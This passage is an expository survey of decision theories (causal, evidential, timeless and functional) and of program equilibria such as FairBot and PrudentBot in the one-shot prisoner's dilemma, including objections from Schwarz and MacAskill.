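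Yudkowsky replied that the dilemma, though interesting, falls outside the class of problems for which he claimed consistency. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to what you decide, but a TDT program responds to how your decision depends on its own. A player who submits CDT therefore faces a different table of payoffs from a player who submits TDT. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might do better by defecting whenever you submit a CDT program, which would give you a reason not to submit one. You might then submit one anyway and dare them to defect. He regarded which side gets to commit first as an open problem.

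### "I cooperate only if you cooperate only if ..."

Earlier in 2009, Yudkowsky had described a gap in his account of the dilemma. He expected two timeless agents to cooperate if they had common knowledge that both were timeless agents, since each would know that the other was in a similar position and running a similar algorithm. But spelling out either agent's reasoning leads to an infinite regress.

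You won't cooperate just because you predict that the other player will, since you could then get 5 by defecting. You will cooperate only if you predict that she will cooperate if and only if you do. She reasons the same way about you. So to tell whether she meets your condition, you have to know whether she thinks you meet hers, and hers depends on whether you think she meets yours. Each time you try to spell out one player's condition, the other's gets longer.

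Yudkowsky used symmetry to avoid working through what each player thinks the other thinks. The players face the same problem and reason about it in the same way, so each can expect the other to reach the corresponding conclusion. You can therefore treat the other player's act as the counterpart of your own, compare only the outcomes in which you both act alike, 3 and 2, and cooperate.

In the diagram with a single node, the regress never starts because your act and hers already depend on the same result. But that symmetry is an assumption built into the diagram, not a result of the procedure. If the diagram instead has two nodes, one for each player's computation, you can set yours to "cooperate" but can't work out the value of hers until you know how she models you. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory has no complete account of computations that depend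 on one another, or that reason about one another without running an exact simulation. Yudkowsky also asked how to stop the regress when the players have different choices available, so that neither act has an obvious counterpart.

Similar algorithms can still produce different results, because each player's estimate of *g* is an input to her decision. Suppose you both use TDT, but you think *g* is 0.9 and she thinks it is 0.5. You cooperate and she defects, so you get 0 and she gets 5. You ran the same algorithm on different inputs, so your computations were different, and your estimate of 0.9 was much too high. Each player can rely on a high value of *g* only if she has good reason to think that the other is relying on it too. Even if it were common knowledge that both use TDT, the players would still need to agree about how closely their computations are connected.

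### What functional decision theory changed

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. The 2010 manuscript postponed its formal algorithm, but Yudkowsky and Soares give an explicit formula for FDT and compare it with the formulas for CDT and EDT.

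The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. A twin who follows functional decision theory (FDT) recognizes that the other twin is going through the same reasoning, so both will reach the same conclusion. She prefers the 3 she gets if both cooperate to the 2 she gets if both defect, so she cooperates. She doesn't think that she is sending the other twin a signal or causing her to do anything.

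A timeless agent would do the same, for nearly the same reason. The two theories differ in how they handle observations. In FDT, what the agent has observed is an input to the function, and the agent asks what would follow if the function gave a certain output for that input. Unlike a timeless agent, it doesn't first rule out the possibilities that conflict with the observation. FDT follows updateless decision theory here, which Wei Dai developed in online discussions with Yudkowsky and others. The twins observe nothing about each other's choices, so the difference doesn't affect them.

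Applying FDT still requires knowing which other things depend on the agent's function. The twins' story stipulates that they reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would change if a mathematical function had a different output. Two strangers who know only that both are rational would need such a method, or some further fact about each other, before either could assign a value to *g*.

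## Cooperation between agents who can read each other

Two strangers may be unable to tell whether they reason alike, but sometimes one can tell what kind of person the other is. The philosopher David Gauthier based a defence of cooperation on this ability in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted a straightforward maximizer, who always chooses the act that serves her best and so defects, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else.

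As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier first argued that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives you the best results you can practically get with people who share it. He then argued that once you have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

The first step is easy if everyone's disposition is visible. Constrained maximizers get 3 from each other and 2 from everyone else, while straightforward maximizers always get 2. But nobody thinks people are fully transparent, so Gauthier also needed the argument to work for people who are merely "translucent". Suppose a fraction *r* of the people you meet are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. With probability *q*, a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, and gets 0 while the other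 gets 5. The two dispositions then have these values:

Constrained: 2 + *rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward: 2 + 3*rq*

The constrained disposition is better when *p*/*q* is above 1 + 2/*r*. If half the population is constrained, constrained people do better only if they recognise a fellow cooperator more than five times as often as they fall for an impostor. If a tenth is constrained, the ratio must be above 21.

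This calculation ignores cases in which one constrained maximizer exploits another by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, allowed for these cases but argued that Gauthier's reasoning has a more serious fault, because it applies only to a single person entering a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, you can't take *r* as given. When *r* is zero, a constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and loses 2 whenever she misjudges someone, so a population of straightforward maximizers has no reason to change.

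Causal decision theorists can accept Gauthier's claim that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate, but reject his claim that acting on that disposition is therefore rational. Similarly, they can advise you to train yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still think that taking only one box is a mistake. If your disposition is a mechanism you can't switch off, it explains why you cooperate but doesn't show that you ought to. If it has changed what you want, you may no longer be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

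### Strategies that depend on strategies

It is also unclear what happens when two players each base their choice on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two players who both adopt the strategy "do the same as the other". They could both cooperate or both defect, and the strategies don't determine which. If one switches to "do the opposite of the other", no pair of acts fits both strategies.

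Nigel Howard avoided the problem in 1971 by arranging conditional strategies in levels. On the lowest level, each player cooperates or defects. On the second, Column can also choose to imitate Row's act or do the opposite. On the third, Row can choose a different act for each of Column's four strategies. Suppose Column imitates, and Row cooperates with an imitator but defects against any other strategy. Then both cooperate and get 3. If Column changes strategy, Row defects and Column gets at most 2. If Row defects against an imitator, both get 2. Neither gains by changing alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

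But Howard's scheme doesn't explain how the players decide who will imitate, or why either should trust the other to carry out a visible intention when abandoning it would give a higher payoff. These questions are less troubling if the players design programs to play for them, because the code that the other side reads is the code that will run, and the program can't deviate from it.

### Programs that recognise copies

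J. V. Howard, a different Howard, published such a program in 1988. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. This instruction isn't circular, because a program can refer to its own text by a standard programming trick called quining. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in 1984. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, McAfee used mathematical logic and Howard used BASIC.

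In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) developed a general theory of games in which each player submits a program, and a computer gives both programs access to both texts before running them. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two texts match and defects if they don't.

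If both players submit this program, both get 3. If only one does, the other faces defection and gets at most 2, so the two programs are in equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since a player who replaced one of them would still face defection.

This solution fails unless the texts match exactly. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to the code would turn it into a different type of player, even though it would run the same way. Two people who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would get 2 each. The program could be given a list of other acceptable programs, but its author would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program to one that recognises a wider class of similar programs.

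Programmers have also tried looser tests. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entries cooperated with any program that contained a particular string announcing that it would cooperate. He says this doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, presumably because a defector can include the string too. But he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent.

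### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more reliable test would examine what the opponent's code does. Running the code may not work, because if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

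FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It never gets 0, as long as its proof system doesn't prove falsehoods. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible.

Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate, using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols that can be encoded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can prove things about what programs do and about what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove.

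Löb's theorem is that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*" only for statements *S* that it can already prove.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *S*" is provable too, because it is equivalent to *L*.
2. If *L* is provable, Peano Arithmetic can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. Combining this with the previous step gives a proof of *S*.
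3. So if *L* is provable, *S* is provable. We are assuming that if *S* is provable, then *S*. It follows that if *L* is provable, then *S*.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to *L*, so we have proved *L*. Since *L* is provable, *S* follows.

Now consider two FairBots, possibly written by different people. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

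1. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
2. So if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
3. If the combined statement "*A* and *B*" is provable, each half is provable.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
5. Peano Arithmetic can establish all this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "*A* and *B*".

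Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The proofs do not assume that either will cooperate, and neither program has to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning.

Löb's theorem doesn't itself favour cooperation. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program defect against each other. FairBots cooperate with each other because their author made cooperation the act that requires a proof and defection the default.

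Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its opponent can't get 5, and the most it can get is 3. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that use different axioms.

As defined, FairBot might have to search through infinitely many proofs. A practical version would stop at some maximum length. Barasz and colleagues point out that two copies of this version still cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof within the limit that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote out the theory of these limited programs in Lean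 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some of their results depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could safely defect and get 5. Under TDT, FairBot should defect, and Barasz and colleagues agree. They imagine that you have a cold and must either stay at home or go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is an unconditional cooperator, yet few people would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

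Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot. Proving that FairBot does so requires showing that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot's second test therefore adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an extra axiom. PrudentBot also passes this test, and the argument from Löb's theorem then shows that it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

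The table shows what your program gets against each opponent. CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

| Your program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
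| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a program looked only at what it could prove about its opponent's behaviour towards it, and provably cooperated with FairBot. FairBot would then provably cooperate in return, just as CooperateBot does. The program couldn't tell FairBot from CooperateBot, so it would cooperate with both.

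PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five opponents in the table, but no program is best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 2. Someone can write an opponent that rewards or punishes any feature of a program, so calling PrudentBot the uniquely rational program requires saying which opponents it is likely to meet.

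### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs may be hard to find in practice. If the opponent is a large neural network, for example, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the opponent's program and found a simple way to stop the endless loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against his, and copies its move.

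Suppose ε is 1% and two of these programs meet. The first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so an average chain contains a hundred runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to TIT FOR TAT, which also begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

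A defector can exploit the program slightly. If ε is 1%, DefectBot gets an average of 2.03 against it, but a cooperator gets 3. More generally, suppose you submit a program that cooperates with probability *s*. Oesterheld's program will cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)*s*, so your expected payoff is

2 + 3ε + *s*(1 − 3ε)

As long as ε is below one third, this is highest when you always cooperate. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are then in equilibrium.

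Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with FairBot. If there were a proof that it cooperates with FairBot for certain, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it would then cooperate for certain. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines this kind of encounter between programs built on different principles. These encounters matter because two designers who can't communicate may choose different methods.

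The method fails with three players because each program has to run two others, each of those runs two more, and the calls multiply faster than random stopping can end them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how many imaginary rounds have already happened. It then simulates those rounds by running every program on a shortened sequence, so the number of rounds falls with each call until it reaches zero. The programs can also respond to the whole history of these rounds instead of just the last one.

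### Whether this is still the prisoner's dilemma

An orthodox game theorist can accept all these results and still say that rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The players in a program game choose programs, not acts, and each program can respond to the other. In the table above, against FairBot, DefectBot gets 2 and another FairBot gets 3, so always defecting no longer dominates. A causal decision theorist would submit FairBot if she expected to meet another, because her choice of program would cause the other program to cooperate. Oesterheld calls the program game an "alternative game". *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) likewise states that reading code allows commitments that are impossible in games where players simply choose acts.

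A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that changing the game doesn't make the answer to the original game wrong. The author replied that the problem as stated already gave each player access to a description of the other, such as source code or a decision theory. The author added that the prisoner's dilemma is usually a game of complete information, in which nothing is hidden.

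Another participant looked up several definitions of complete information and found that it covers the players' available acts and their payoffs, but not what they plan to do. For instance, some sources count chess as a game of complete information, although players don't tell each other their plans. This seems right, so the usual description of the dilemma doesn't include players reading each other's code.

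The same participant gave a good example of how reading changes the outcome. Suppose you write a rational agent that cooperates with other rational agents. I copy your code and add one line that makes my version defect against yours. If the agents can't read each other's code, mine gets 5 and yours gets 0. If they can, yours sees the extra line and defects, and both get 2.

Duclaux and colleagues model how well programs can read each other by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution always identifies the actual program, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If it stays the same whatever the opponent submits, a program can't respond to its opponent, and the players are effectively choosing acts in the original game. Most real encounters fall between these extremes, since people usually know something about each other. LaVictoire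 and colleagues defend studying full code-reading on the grounds that it is the limiting case of this ordinary knowledge.

The reply to the objection is stronger if the players have common knowledge of their decision procedures and not only of their rationality. Orthodox theorists don't usually make this assumption in either of its two senses. It might mean that each player happens to be right about the other's procedure, in which case a player who secretly changed hers would go undetected, as in the example of the extra line. Or it might mean that each player would know the other's procedure whatever it was. The original description would then already include the kind of transparency that program games make explicit, and it's fair to say that code-reading doesn't change the game.

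Program games also move the question of rationality from the agents to the people who design them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) acknowledge in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this sidesteps how an agent should itself reason or learn. FairBot, for example, contains no payoffs, so its designer has to do the comparing of 3 with 2. These results therefore can't show that an agent deciding whether to cooperate should do so. When Barasz and colleagues addressed whether their theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single play, they answered "no, not yet", mainly because real agents can't exchange code with perfect reliability.

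### The payoffs that program equilibria can support

Tennenholtz's comparison of texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose the programs may choose an act at random, with whatever probabilities their authors specify. He proved that a set of expected payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, which means that the players could produce it by choosing their acts independently with some probabilities.
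- It is individually rational, which means that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her to if they were trying to punish her and she responded as well as she could.

Results of this kind are known as folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that game theorists knew before anyone published it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, you can hold the other player to 2 by defecting. Let *x* be the probability that you cooperate and *y* the probability that she does. The expected payoffs are

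You: 3*y* + 2(1 − *x*)

Her: 3*x* + 2(1 − *y*)

Both are at least 2 when *y* is between 2*x*/3 and 3*x*/2. A program equilibrium can support any such combination.

| You cooperate | She cooperates | Your payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 2 | 2 |
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 |
| 90% of the time | 80% of the time | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Always | Two thirds of the time | 2 | 3.67 |

To make a row of the table an equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which lists the row's probabilities and compares the two submitted texts. If the texts match, each program cooperates with the probability listed for its player; otherwise it defects. A player who submits a different program gets at most 2, so she can't gain by switching. No equilibrium can give a player less than 2, because she could get at least that much by submitting DefectBot.

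The programs in Tennenholtz's theorem randomise independently. In some games, programs that coordinated their random choices could reach further payoffs, and Fortnow's *Program equilibria and discounted computation time* (2009) credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem that includes those payoffs. Coordination adds no payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because independent choices already produce every average of the four outcomes.

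Tennenholtz's proof still relies on exact copies. Cooper and colleagues showed that programs that simulate each other can support any feasible payoffs above the punishment level if they share a source of random numbers. Without one, simulation can't achieve the full range in every game, but they proved a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's act. The prisoner's dilemma used here is such a game, because the other player's cooperation always adds 3 to your payoff and your own defection always adds 2.

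Neither folk theorem determines which of the supported payoffs the players will get. If you submit Tennenholtz's program for 3 each and the other player submits the one that would give her 3.67, the texts won't match, so both programs will defect and each of you will get 2.

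## Whether one player's choice bears on the other's

In the original game, neither player can read the other's program, so each must estimate what the other will do. To compare cooperating with defecting, you must imagine at least one act that you won't perform, and the theories differ on what else to change when you do. Under CDT, you change your own act and its effects but hold the other player's act fixed, which is the independence premise Bonanno identified. Under EDT, you also change your opinion about anything your act is evidence of. Under TDT, you change the result of the computation behind your act and everything else that depends on that result.

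Yudkowsky points out that CDT and EDT multiply the same utilities by different probabilities, so their followers can want exactly the same things and disagree only about what would happen. An experiment can't settle this dispute because it can't reveal what would have followed from an act you didn't perform.

Yudkowsky thinks TDT has an advantage even so, because a timeless agent can check her predictions by trying the other act. Suppose a causal agent expects both herself and her exact twin to defect, and predicts that cooperating would get her 0. If she cooperates anyway, on a whim, her twin has the same whim and she gets 3, as a timeless agent would have predicted. The causal theorist prefers a different test, in which an outside force makes her cooperate and leaves her twin alone. She then gets 0, as she predicted. The tests differ in whether the twin's act changes along with hers, so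 you can't choose between them without having already chosen between the theories.

A commenter on Schwarz's post recommends a 1991 paper by the philosopher John Leslie, who called the first way of thinking "quasi-causation". On this view, if you have a perfect clone and you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too.

### Vouchers and bets

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example that replaces the twin with the past state of the universe. You choose a red or a blue voucher. Dave examines the state of the universe 24 hours ago. He pays $10 for your voucher if that state was going to cause you to choose blue, and $1 otherwise. He adds $5 for any red voucher. You can't affect yesterday, so red is worth $5 more whatever yesterday was like, and a causal agent takes it. She gets $6, while people who take blue get $10.

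If the universe is deterministic, you can't imagine choosing otherwise while keeping both the past and the laws of nature the same. A causal theorist keeps the past and imagines that the laws were briefly broken. This fits the ordinary idea that nobody can change the past. But everyone who actually takes blue had a past that led to that choice, and Dave ends up worse off as a result. A convinced two-boxer will probably say the same about Dave as about Newcomb's predictor, but she can't blame an unreliable prediction.

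The essay also offers readers a real bet. You pay $10 to pick A or B, and a program that has tried to predict your pick has put $20.50 on the option it expects you not to choose. If you think the money is equally likely to be on either, you expect to gain an average of 25 cents a round. If the program is right 70% of the time, you lose an average of $3.85. The author claims that a follower of CDT has to accept the bet, but this doesn't seem to follow. The player pays before picking, so a follower of CDT who knows how predictable she is can foresee her losses and decline.

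Yudkowsky's version removes that way out by making everything a single choice. He adds a third button to Newcomb's problem that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full. The bet returns $500 if it is. If the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, a causal agent may expect to gain $215 from the bet. She will nearly always lose it, because the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both. To avoid this, she has to predict her own choice before she makes it and revise the 63% accordingly.

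A causal agent can accept that correction without cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. When she notices that she is about to defect, she may conclude that a player like her will probably defect too. But defecting still gets her 2 more than cooperating, whatever she thinks the other player will do.

### How often the players must match

With the payoffs used here, an evidential agent cooperates only if the other player is more than five sixths (about 83%) likely to match her choice, whether she cooperates or defects.

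The threshold comes from two differences in the payoffs. Exploiting the other player is worth 5 more than being exploited, and mutual cooperation is worth 1 more than mutual defection, so the players must match more than five times as often as they differ. Dividing the first difference by the sum of the two gives the threshold of 5/6. The same formula works for other versions of the game if each additional dollar or year in prison counts as much as the last.

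| Version | Exploiting minus being exploited | Mutual cooperation minus mutual defection | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoffs used here | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Sentences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Hofstadter's game with his friends | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Schwarz's twins, with sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years | 10 | 4 | 71% |

A record of past matches can be misleading, because an evidential agent's decision depends on the chance of a match given each act. Suppose nine people in ten defect, and everyone chooses independently. A defector will match her opponent 90% of the time, but a cooperator only 10%. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.3 and defecting 2.3, so an evidential agent defects.

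### Chewing gum

EDT and TDT both recommend cooperating with an exact twin. They differ in Yudkowsky's example of a gene that causes both throat abscesses and a liking for gum. Chewing gum cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it.

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. An evidential agent puts her risk of death at about 81% if she chews and 20% if she doesn't, so she avoids gum. A causal agent thinks she is equally likely to have the gene either way, so she chews.

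A timeless agent asks where the correlation comes from. If everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing once they had read the research, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore imagines that people without the gene run a computation that results in avoiding gum, while people with it run one that results in chewing. The gene determines which computation a person runs but can't change the result of either. If the carriers' computation had resulted in avoiding gum, they would all still have had the gene and more of them would have died, so a timeless agent chews.

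Evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in 1984. The gene presumably works by making people want gum. If you notice that you want some, you already have whatever evidence about your genes chewing it would give you, so EDT recommends chewing. Schwarz adds that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued convincingly that a medical case would have to be highly unusual for the theory to go wrong.

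Some people may not be able to detect the desire. Eells suggested that they could treat a tentative decision as evidence, reconsider, and repeat the process until their decision settled. Yudkowsky objects that this process might never end. Eells also concluded that the process would lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a defence that prevents EDT from endorsing bad medical advice may also remove its argument for cooperating.

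We can build a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure. Suppose 95% of the people in one town cooperate and 95% of the people in another defect, purely out of local habit. You and your opponent grew up in the same town, but you have no idea which one. Whatever you do, there is a 90.5% chance that she does the same, so an evidential agent in your position would value cooperating at about 2.7 and defecting at about 2.3, and would therefore cooperate.

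Now suppose you notice an urge to cooperate, and it convinces you that you live in the cooperative town. You then expect your opponent to cooperate 95% of the time whatever you decide. Cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 4.85, so EDT now recommends defecting. A timeless agent would have defected from the start, because the other player's habit doesn't depend on the agent's computation.

| Opponent | CDT | EDT | TDT |
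|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Someone from your town, before you notice the urge | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Someone from your town, after you notice it | Defect | Defect | Defect |

If Eells was right about Newcomb's problem, EDT's answer for the twin should probably change too. But an exact twin notices the same urge as you and keeps reasoning as you do. Until you both decide, her final act still depends on reasoning that neither of you has finished, so it is hard to see how you could learn everything relevant about her from your urge.

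### Supposing that a computation had another result

Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. He finds its advice to cooperate with a twin "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also makes the more technical objection that an FDT agent has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 7 × 8 is 54.

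Mathematicians sometimes suppose something false, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends cooperating, then supposing that it recommends defecting lets you derive both that you would get 2 and that you would get 5, so you couldn't use these results to choose between the acts.

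Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still make sense. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have the output she is imagining. She would then be certain of the arithmetic while rejecting something that follows from it, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid.

The best reply to both points is that an agent who hasn't finished deciding doesn't know which output is the impossible one. Yudkowsky notes that before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Anyone who is unsure what 678 × 987 is already breaks the rule about certainty, because basic arithmetic implies the answer, so the second point applies to every reasoner with limited computing power. The reply seems enough to justify considering both outputs, but it doesn't show how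 to work out what else would be different if one of them were correct.

That gap matters when an agent decides how far the effects of her supposition extend. Schwarz asks whether, if FDT gave a different output for one problem, it would also give different outputs for others. If so, an agent might choose an act in the prisoner's dilemma because of its consequences in a quite different situation.

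Schwarz suggests that you could instead suppose you are the kind of agent who cooperates. That is possible, but what your twin would do depends on how you imagine it. She will cooperate too if you were already that kind of agent before anyone copied you, but not if only you are different.

He also rejects Yudkowsky's charge that causal theorists imagine one computation giving two results. When a causal theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, she imagines that your decision procedure tells you to take one box. In the twin case, she imagines that your procedure no longer matches your twin's. Two brains can differ in this way without contradiction. But she has to stop treating you as twins while she works out what you would get by acting differently.

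In one of Schwarz's cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You prefer a miserable life to none, so under FDT you should have children. An agent following causal decision theory in your position would not have children and would have a much better life. One commenter objected that if every ancestor faced the same choice, the regress makes the story inconsistent. Schwarz answered that he hadn't assumed the father's choice was certain to match yours.

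William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes an even harsher case. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and taking that box will burn you to death. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times left the bomb because she expected you to choose the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if FDT's output were to take it, the predictor would almost certainly have left no bomb. Abram Demski replied that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that applied before the prediction. By that standard, people who would take the left-hand box nearly always save $100. This is a good reason to want such a policy in advance, but it offers little to someone who can already see the bomb.

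Both cases depend on how FDT treats what an agent already knows, such as that she exists or that she can see a bomb. Players in separate rooms, however, have observed nothing about each other's choices, so one can reject FDT's advice in those two cases and still think that a player should cooperate with her twin.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill's other objections apply more directly to the dilemma. He points out that a predictor needn't run anything like your algorithm. It might only look at where you come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT seems to treat this as only a statistical correlation, so it recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept that recommendation. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend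 on how the predictor worked.

He also worries that tiny changes to a case could reverse FDT's advice. Suppose some physical trait causes people to take one box and also, by a separate route, causes money to appear in it. This is like the gum case, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the trait affects the money only through a person who looks at it and fills the box for likely one-boxers. That person is a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. But we can make the person gradually less aware of what they are doing, until they are just another link in a physical process, and at some point FDT's recommendation has to switch.

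A timeless agent can reply that she becomes gradually less confident that the prediction depends on her computation. Any theory that compares expected payoffs changes its advice at some point as a probability falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, TDT changes its advice when the chance that the other player runs the agent's computation passes two thirds. But this reply assumes that there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her computation.

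MacAskill thinks that physical processes alone don't determine which algorithm a calculator is running. In his example, two calculators are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the second calculator computes the negative of each answer. But if people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators are doing the same sum. He concludes that functional decision theory's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

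Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that FDT relies on "subjunctive dependence", a relation between separate implementations of one function. A defender doesn't have to say that the foreign calculator runs exactly the same algorithm as ours. If you have inspected both machines completely but haven't done the sum, seeing 7336 on our screen lets you predict −7336 on the foreign one, whatever the foreigners mean by the sign. Yudkowsky introduced a node for an abstract computation to represent the kind of connection that remains after inspection, and the diagram can include a rule that reverses the sign for the second screen.

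MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some interpretation, imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy. The same test helps here. If you can find the matching interpretation only by first observing the economy, knowing the algorithm's output wouldn't have helped you predict what the economy does, so you have no reason to connect the two in the diagram.

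This test makes the connection depend on what a particular reasoner knows and can work out. It also requires her to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and Yudkowsky offers no rule for doing so beyond asking a mathematician. MacAskill is right that the theory is incomplete without such a rule. Demski replied that other theories face the problem too. EDT, for example, faces it when the agent is a program that can prove what it will do.

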